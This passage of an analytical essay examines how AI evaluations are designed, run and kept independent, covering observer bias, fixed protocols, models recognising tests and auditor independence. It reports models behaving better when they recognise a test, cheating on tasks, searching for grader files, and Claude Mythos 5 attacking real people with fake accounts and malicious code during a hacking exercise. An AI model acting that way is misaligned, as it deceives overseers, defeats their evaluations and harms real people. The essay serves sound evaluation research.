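An AI administrator can make the same mistake by looking for technical faults only when the model fails. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the administrator reruns half of its failures in case something went wrong. The reruns raise the expected score by 0.5 × 40 × 0.6 = 12 points, even if none of the original runs had a technical fault. Rerunning half of the successes as well would lower it by 0.5 × 60 × 0.4 = 12 points, back to 60%.

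Medical researchers have studied a bias closer to that of a test's designer. In a clinical trial, the person judging whether a patient has improved may know who received the new treatment and hope that it works. Hróbjartsson explains in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* that comparing different trials is a poor way to study this bias, because trials that hide the treatment from assessors may also be larger and better run. It is more reliable to compare assessors within the same trial, where some knew the treatment, others did not, and both groups judged the same patients.

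The review found 24 trials of this kind. Assessors who knew the treatment reported substantially larger benefits when rating patients on subjective scales, according to *Clinical trials with nonblinded outcome assessors have high observer bias* (Medical Xpress, 2013). An earlier review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), applied the same method to yes-or-no outcomes and also found substantial bias.

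A designer who marks a test can be in the same position as these assessors. Someone who has argued publicly that models can or cannot plan ahead may read a half-right plan as a success or a failure accordingly. The risk is highest for essays, plans and conversations. It is lower when a program compares a number with the answer key, though the designer may still have to decide how to treat an answer in an unexpected format.

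A test's organisers can measure how much knowing a model's name biases markers by having two groups mark the same answers and telling only one group which model wrote them. Suppose that among 200 answers, the informed markers accept 16 that the others reject, and reject 4 that the others accept. Knowing the name has then raised the score by 12 answers, or 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2. Markers may still recognise a model by its style when its name is hidden, which the organisers can check by asking them to guess the model. If there are five models and markers guess right much more than a fifth of the time, the marking is not really blind.

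The medical evidence supports hiding the model's identity from scorers, including a designer who scores. It does not show that someone other than the designer should run the test. The assessors in those trials only judged the results of a treatment, whereas an administrator's choices are more like choosing the dose. None of these studies compares designers who ran their own tests with outsiders who ran the same tests, so the case for strict separation rests on analogy.

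### What designers know

The main argument against strict separation is that designers are often the best people to run their own tests. A designer knows that a task needs a particular file, that a good solution takes two hours, or that a certain error message means the test environment has crashed. An administrator without this knowledge may record a broken run as a failure by the model.

Mistakes in running a test can be hard to notice. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through one hosting service, the setting for how much to reason never reached the model, which did equally well at all three levels. Epoch could see that something was wrong because it was comparing the levels. An administrator who ran only the highest level would have seen a plausible score and had no reason to question it.

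In a test of dangerous abilities, this kind of error could lead to an unsafe release. Suppose a company must add safeguards if its model scores above 50% on a test of laboratory skills. The designer, who knows which reference tools the tasks call for, would measure 58%. An independent administrator who is new to the test and uses the default tools measures 47%, so the company releases the model without the safeguards. An 11-point difference is within the range that Epoch reports for a change of scaffold. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the administrator's independence makes the wrong score more convincing.

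This objection is strong if a separate administrator gets only the questions and an answer key, but weaker if the administrator also gets good instructions, since a designer can write down most of what a task requires. The argument also applies to developers, who know their models better than any designer does. If skill at elicitation were all that mattered, the developer should run the test, even though it has an interest in a low score on dangerous abilities.

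Designers can also miss flaws in their own tests. They may assume that a task needs the approach they had in mind and give the model only the tools for that approach. Someone new to the test may notice an ambiguous instruction that the designer reads correctly out of habit. A second person can therefore improve a test as well as guard against bias, if there is time to fix any problems they find before the run that counts.

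### A fixed protocol

The designer's knowledge and the administrator's independence are easier to combine if most of the exchange between them happens before the run. The designer can put that knowledge into a protocol, which is a full set of instructions for running and scoring the test, and can then answer questions without seeing the results. It could work like this:

1. The designer writes the protocol. It sets the prompt, scaffold, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. It also says what counts as a failed run, how often to repeat one, when to drop an item and how to mark an unclear answer.
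2. The administrator pilots the protocol on other models, including an older one whose score is already known. The designer may watch, read every transcript and correct the instructions. To keep the real items secret, they use spare items or run open-weight models on their own machines.
3. The custodian stores a dated copy of the final protocol before the administrator has access to the new model.
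4. The administrator runs the new model and records every prompt, answer and error.
5. If something seems to have gone wrong, the administrator sends the designer a written question. It describes the fault, but not the model, its scores, or whether the answer was right.
6. The designer replies in writing. The administrator adds the reply to the protocol and applies it to every affected run, whether the model succeeded or failed.
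7. Scorers mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
8. The administrator reports the score together with the questions, the replies and any departure from the protocol.
9. The designer may then read the transcripts. If the designer thinks the test understated the model's ability, the administrator can do another run and report it separately from the first.

Epoch AI already publishes the prompt, answer and score for each question in many of its evaluations, and keeps an internal record of the exact version of the code behind each run. The custodian of a private test cannot publish the prompts, but can keep the same records for a reviewer. Readers would not have had to guess at the budgets and scaffolds behind o3's two scores if they had been given such a record.

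The pilot also replaces some of the experience the designer would have brought to the run. If the administrator gets 61% from an old model that should score about 75%, and the gap is too large to be chance, the problem is probably in the instructions or the equipment. The designer can look for the cause without knowing anything about the new model.

A protocol that suits old models may not suit a new one. Epoch found that the largest gpt-oss model needed more than 32,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and some hosts did not allow that many. A protocol that copied an older model's limit would have cut the new model's answers short. The designer can avoid this by writing a rule instead of a fixed limit, for example that the administrator doubles the limit until fewer than 1% of answers are cut off. A program can detect when an answer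 is cut off, so nobody has to look at the score to apply the rule.

The administrator's written questions can unintentionally reveal how the run is going. A designer who receives 30 messages about crashes, for example, can infer that it is probably going badly. To obscure this, a third person could collect the questions and mix in some from the pilot, though a small team may not think this worth the effort. A team that can't spare a separate administrator could still fix the protocol in advance, log every change and have others mark the answers blind.

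Tests for dangerous abilities need more than one run under a fixed protocol. The fixed run lets a regulator compare models under the same conditions, but the regulator also needs to know what someone determined to get the most from the model could do with it. After the fixed run, the designer and the developer's engineers could each try to raise the score with other prompts, tools and budgets, while the administrator keeps the records. Choosing the best of these attempts will overstate the model's ability somewhat. When the decision is whether to require safeguards, overstating an ability is usually a less serious mistake than missing one.

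## Whether a model can tell it is being tested

An independent administrator with a fixed protocol can still get a misleading result if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies to a user or ignores a restriction. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems, so recognition distorts the score only if the model cheats or fails on purpose.

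### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and in 10% of the rest. The evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. The rate in real use would be 10%, if the model never mistakes real use for a test. If the model recognised only 30% of its tests, the measured rate would rise to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%, which is closer to the rate in real use but still too low.

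A new model can therefore look safer than the old one only because it recognises more tests. If the share of tests recognised rises from 30% to 60% and nothing else changes, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 7.3% to 4.6%.

Evaluators can only partly correct for this by dropping every run in which the model says it suspects a test. Suppose the model says so in 20% of runs and silently recognises the test in another 40%. It has then recognised the test in half of the remaining runs, and the measured rate rises only to 5.5%.

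Recognising a test can also make a model look worse, because a model that takes a scene for fiction may do things it would not do to real people. If a model recognises 60% of tests, and misbehaves in 10% of those and 1% of the rest, the evaluator measures a misbehaviour rate of 6.4% when the rate in real use is 1%. Halving recognition to 30% lowers the measured rate to 3.7%.

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in real use as in a test it does not recognise. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a model for which this is false, because it misbehaves only when it is sure the situation is real. Such a model would pass even a test it could not recognise, and an evaluator could catch it only by giving it convincing evidence of real use. The paper proposes making real use look more like a test, so that the model never becomes sure.

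### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure whether a model can recognize a test by showing it a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. They report the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents working with tools. Li and colleagues updated the method for EvalDetectBench, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a wording that works well on one model can fail on another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google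 scored higher than its predecessors.

These figures probably overstate how often models recognise tests unprompted, since a model may recognise a test only when asked. They also depend on the materials and the wording of the question. Every model that Li and colleagues tried rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini, so the choice of conversations can change the ranking. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two work-like benchmarks as tests when asked about their motive, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about their origin.

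Smaller models often react only to the format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 24 of 37 open models did better than chance at identifying tests among 500 chat transcripts, and the best scored 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions improved recognition more than making it larger did. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of 5,733 prompts in which some ordinary requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked casual. Two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 dropped to about chance because they called almost anything in exam format a test.

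OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of tests as tests, and mislabelled only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). This is a clearer separation than Li and colleagues found for any model. The two studies used different tests and conversations, so their recognition rates reflect those materials as well as the models.

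Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

To detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, Heidari and colleagues recorded the internal activity of their six open models on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the average difference in activity within the pairs as a scale for scoring other prompts. At the best layer of each model, the scale separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, though picking the best of many layers inflates that figure.

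A prompt's place on the scale hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation was always below 0.19, and in four of the six models a randomly chosen scale did at least as well. The scale and the remarks are still connected, because models mentioned tests more often when the researchers pushed their internal activity towards the test end. Counting these remarks is therefore a poor way to measure how often a model recognises a test.

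The remarks can still be frequent enough to stop an evaluation. In early 2026, Apollo Research, the outside evaluator mentioned in the first section, was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for signs of misalignment and declined to give an assessment for this reason. Apollo writes and runs its own tests, but its independence from Anthropic did not make them harder for the model to recognise. Independence did make it easier for Apollo to admit that it had learned too little, which a company about to release a model has less reason to do.

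In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo, had already described an experimental model whose remarks about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Apollo also edited models' reasoning to see whether recognising a test affected their behaviour. Removing thoughts about a test made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. Hobbhahn warned that a model might still recognise a test after its visible thoughts about it were removed.

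Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are in a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% with an added line stating that a grader would assess the answer, but it also fell, to 12.2%, with a line stating that the situation was real. The models may have been reacting to any hint that the answer mattered.

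A model's guess about the purpose of a test may affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar moments of real use, when an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, though some of the gap may have arisen because the tests were harder than the real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test measured. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

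One informal experiment appears to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the line also hints at the benchmark's purpose, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

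Anthropic's audits suggest that its models often act differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model classified 43% of the audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 as cases where this recognition had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse. If recognition had prevented all misbehaviour in the 43%, and the other 57% reflected real use, the true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1/0.57).

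### The UK institute's replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and the model treated real people as part of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

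In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

The belief that nothing was real may therefore have been more an excuse for the bad behaviour than a cause of it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated. This is sensible, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is dangerous.

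Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The attack rate alone cannot show which explanation is correct, as in the example where measured misbehaviour fell from 7.3% to 4.6%.

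### Four clues

Separating design, custody and administration affects a model's ability to recognize a test only if it changes what the model can notice. At least four kinds of clue can reveal a test.

| Clue | Example | Effect of separating jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Published descriptions | A paper about the test in the training data | Helps if the custodian keeps descriptions secret |
| Style of the items | Exam phrasing, or a request for a file called `solution.py` | None by itself |
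| Traces of the testing software | A grading script in the model's folder | Can harm if one administrator uses the same set-up everywhere |
| Implausible situations | An invented company that leaves a password in plain view | Can harm if the designer has no access to real conversations |

A model that has read about a test may recognise it. The experimental model in Hobbhahn's talk often said that it remembered a task, and it called some tasks "Redwood" tasks, apparently after the safety research group of that name. Keeping a new test's description from the public and the developer removes this clue, but a model can still learn from the developer's own training what safety tests generally look like. Li and colleagues note that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

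Keeping a test private does little to stop a model from recognising its style. GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private OpenAI tests as tests, compared with 99.9% and 100% for two public ones. Williams and colleagues found that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format. Outside writers produce the same features if they write exam questions. Using ten writers instead of one may vary the style, but not if the designer makes them all follow one template.

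The designer could also ask existing models to pick out the items that look like tests, and rewrite those. This takes little effort, but it can change how hard an item is. Hobbhahn worries that with such methods a model might still recognise tests but stop mentioning them.

Models sometimes search for traces of the testing software. The experimental model regularly looked through its files for names such as `grader.py`. Keeping the marking program on another machine, as secrecy already requires, removes that clue, but folder names, tool messages and standard instructions remain as clues. If an institute runs 20 tests on the same set-up, a model that has learned to recognise that set-up can recognise all 20. Splitting the tests evenly among five set-ups means that a model that has learned one of them can recognise only four tests.

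The developer has an advantage here because it can run tests on the system that serves its customers. An outside administrator can get part of that advantage by using an ordinary customer account. This also keeps the developer from knowing which requests belong to the test, though it may block the account if the requests are about dangerous subjects.

Separation can do the most harm by making test scenarios less plausible. An outside designer who has never seen real traffic has to invent the users, companies and files. Hobbhahn said that Apollo now spends part of its time making its scenarios believable, and that models' factual errors complicate this work. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini rejected the premise that models called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo had to rewrite a scenario about the model's successor.

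Developers can avoid most of this invention by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow such use, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies for misbehaviour, and compare the results with real use after release.

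When OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.2, the model labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools' responses depend on files and websites that have since changed, so OpenAI had another model imitate those responses. At first, a judge asked to tell a real run from a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original code, records of past responses and other help.

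Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts of misbehaviour based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. That is a moderate loss of accuracy for anyone testing a chatbot, but WildChat contains no examples of agents using tools.

The developer could instead hand over recent conversations and let an outside administrator draw the sample, run the model and publish the result. That would combine realistic material with independence, if the privacy rules allowed it. The conversations would also have to be newer than the model's training data, or the developer might already have trained on them.

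Rare failures are hard to find in real conversations. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. So test designers still have to invent situations that tempt a model to do serious harm, and those situations are often the least believable.

### The Volkswagen test

Volkswagen exploited a predictable test in the same way. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, recalls how the US Environmental Protection Agency found in 2015 that Volkswagen cars switched to a low-pollution mode during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official test ran the car on rollers through a published cycle of speeds and stops, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software that recognised it.

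Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable measuring equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests. Regulators investigated, and more than a year after the researchers published their results, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed the software.

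Even an independent laboratory would have got the same clean result by repeating the official cycle, because the software responded only to the car's movements. The road test succeeded because its conditions were close to ordinary driving. The same researchers planned and ran it, so the case does not support the strict claim that designers should not run their own tests.

The comparison has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. It is also harder to check how a model behaves outside tests. The researchers could drive an ordinary car wherever they liked, but most real use of a leading model takes place on its developer's servers, where only the developer can observe it.

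Gal argues for a separation close to the strict one. Whoever designs a measure of safety should try to remove flaws that exaggerate the risk, while a red team, whose job is to make the model fail, should search for prompts that raise the measured risk. One person doing both jobs might search half-heartedly, or tune the prompts on the secret items to get a dramatic result. These incentives are a good reason to give the search to someone else, but a different red team using the same recognisable questions would have the same trouble with evaluation awareness.

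### Keeping tests away from models

Designers could go further and keep everything about a benchmark, including its method, its results and discussion of it, out of any text that a model might read, so that models cannot learn to recognise the test from descriptions of it. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes a milder version, in which developers filter details of particular tests and monitoring methods out of the training data of potentially dangerous models, but people can still read those details. Cam is confident that this would help somewhat, but acknowledges that the case rests on intuition and conceptual argument and needs experiments.

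Under complete isolation, customers could not tell what a score meant, other researchers could not build on the test, and only a small group could find its mistakes. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems even though its general design was public. If a benchmark's design were secret, readers would have to trust its makers about what it measures as well as about the answers. An outside reviewer who had promised secrecy could restore some of that trust, but other researchers still could not copy the method.

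Readers lose nothing from filtering, but it depends on the developer. Filtering would miss paraphrases and discussion, as it does with leaked questions. A model trained on filtered data would also know less about testing, so it would be less useful to people who want help writing or checking evaluations. A model with web access could look up the missing descriptions during the test unless the administrator blocked them.

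The benefit is probably modest, because isolation removes only one of the four clues. GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's private tests almost every time. Heidari and colleagues found that the Olmo models could already distinguish test prompts from real conversations before any instruction training, and were better at it afterwards. In Apollo's work, remarks about tests became more common during later training even when the researchers had removed examples containing such remarks. Filtering the original web text would not prevent that increase.

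A reasonable compromise is for the designer to publish what the test measures, how the scoring works and what the reviewers found, but to withhold details that would identify a particular scene, such as the names of invented companies, the standard instructions and the layout of the files. The designer can publish these details once the test is no longer in use. Since knowing a test's purpose seems to affect a model's behaviour more than knowing that it is a test, the administrator should also check that nothing in the model's instructions reveals the purpose.

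### The missing experiment

No study has varied who designs a test and who administers it while measuring whether models recognise it as a test. Research on evaluation awareness compares models, formats and instructions, so claims about how separating these roles affects recognition are inferences from the clues that can reveal a test.

An experiment could test the strict claim directly. Two outside organisations, A and B, would each write 600 items to the same test outline. Each would then run all 1,200 items on the same model, using its own set-up. Half of the 2,400 runs would be by the organisation that wrote the item and half by the other one. Each organisation's items and each set-up would appear equally often in both halves, so a difference between the halves could not come from A's writing style or B's software alone.

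The researchers would measure recognition in every run by showing the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, and by searching the original reasoning for remarks about tests. If the developer allowed it, they would also examine the model's internal activity. They would grade the behaviour separately, without knowing who had run the item. Reliably detecting a difference as large as that between 4.6% and 7.3% misbehaviour would take about 1,200 runs in each half, which this design provides. Several pairs of organisations would be better than one, since A and B might work unusually well or badly together.

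The developer could join as a third designer and administrator, which would make nine combinations. Only some outside writers should receive real conversations to work from. If the developer's items proved hardest to recognise as tests no matter who ran them, and outside writers with real conversations did equally well, then access to those conversations would matter more for evaluation awareness than separating the jobs.

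## Who employs, pays and edits the evaluator

An outside evaluator can get unreleased models, real conversations or interviews with engineers only from the developer. The evaluator may also rely on the developer for income, or need its permission to publish. Any of these dependencies can undo a careful division of jobs, because an evaluator who expects to lose money or access over an unfavorable result has a reason to judge the model leniently. The best evidence comes from Indian factories, where economists changed who chose, paid and checked the pollution auditors but kept the auditors' tasks the same.

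### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the auditors were formally independent. The regulator recertified each team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and that at most plants the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

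Working with the regulator, the economists divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group kept the old rules, and the other followed new ones for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
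4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often by recording them as just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution at plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate figures.

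In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the second group got all of them. The new fee was almost double the old price, so some of the improvement may have come from paying enough for proper measurements. Duflo and colleagues found some non-randomized evidence that the bonuses made reports even more accurate. They also expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with repeat checks.

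The repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy in AI. A second organisation could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests under the same protocol. If the evaluator had misreported ten results, the second organisation would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rerunning at least one of them. A common fund, financed by the government or by a charge on all developers, could also pay evaluators a fixed fee.

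Random assignment is harder because there are only a handful of evaluators and they have different specialities. Bonuses for accuracy would work only where a second measurement can show who was right. A second engineer can check a reading of the sulphur dioxide in a chimney, but a second evaluator can only offer another opinion on whether a model is likely to sabotage its developer. A bonus for agreement would encourage both evaluators to give whichever answer seemed safest.

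None of these changes would help with evaluation awareness. Plants in both groups knew in advance when the auditor would visit and could run more cleanly that day, much as a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

The plants also had less power over their auditors than AI developers have over evaluators. The law required an audit, and the auditor's report went to the regulator. An AI developer can usually refuse an evaluator access and often has a say in what the evaluator publishes, and changing who pays the evaluator removes neither power.

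### Eight current arrangements

The table shows who does each job in eight kinds of AI evaluation, who pays, and who controls the published result.

| Arrangement | Designs | Holds the items | Runs | Scores | Pays | Controls the published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| METR's assessments at Anthropic | METR | METR; Anthropic holds the internal records | METR | METR | METR's funders | METR, but Anthropic may redact |
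| UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK government | UK AISI |
| CAISI | CAISI, or outsiders if the test is public | CAISI, or anyone if the test is public | CAISI | CAISI | US government | CAISI |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath | Epoch AI and outside mathematicians | Epoch AI; OpenAI has many of the problems | Epoch AI | Epoch AI | OpenAI paid for the original problems | Epoch AI |
| ARC Prize's unpublished tasks | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | Donors, including AI companies | ARC Prize |
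| Scale AI's private leaderboards | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI, which sells data to developers | Scale AI |
| Public benchmark run by a developer | Outside researchers | Anyone | Developer | Developer, usually with the designers' program | Developer pays for the run | Developer |

UK AISI and Scale AI both design, hold, run and score their own tests. UK AISI is publicly funded, while Scale AI does business with companies whose models it ranks.

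Public funding does not guarantee an evaluator access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two agencies as voluntary. If OpenAI ended those agreements, the agencies could still test its released models as ordinary customers, but could no longer examine models before release.

UK AISI has been willing to publish bad news. On 4 August 2026, it reported Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real people and organisations, and Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident eleven weeks later.

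### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so METR's staff would see the material instead and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company.

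Anthropic supplied the six-person METR team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, cannot veto its reports.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced assessments by four outside organisations. One of them, Transluce, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

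| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
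| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the company's monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, which removes one source of influence. OpenAI still provides the computing power and equipment, approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

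It will also give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members do not run the company day to day, but they are still part of OpenAI's governance.

Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because the most damaging evidence about a training method may also be a trade secret. Readers can at least see that evidence is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it.

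OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A delay makes sense for a security hole that a criminal could exploit, but it does more harm when the finding bears on whether to release a model, because the company may release the model before the report appears.

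Several researchers said the programme fell short of the September promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow assignments and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and she argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

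OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees OpenAI had not approved in advance. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* was reporting that the limits might leave Apollo unable to settle the questions it was investigating.

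The prospect of future gain can influence an evaluator as much as its present income. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to please that developer, even if the evaluation is free. OpenAI's terms for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

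### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show what extra access can reveal and how much of it reaches the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

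METR's reviewers read a version of Anthropic's Risk Report that included material the company had withheld from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were much less convinced by the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

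Some of the withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the evidence in the public version suggested. They based this view on a document alone, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced employee-like access.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change while the company reviewed the draft. The right to veto can still distort what the public learns, because readers may never hear of a blocked review, and an evaluator may soften a draft to avoid a veto.

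When METR had more access, it could publish less of its evidence. In November it used extensive private data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

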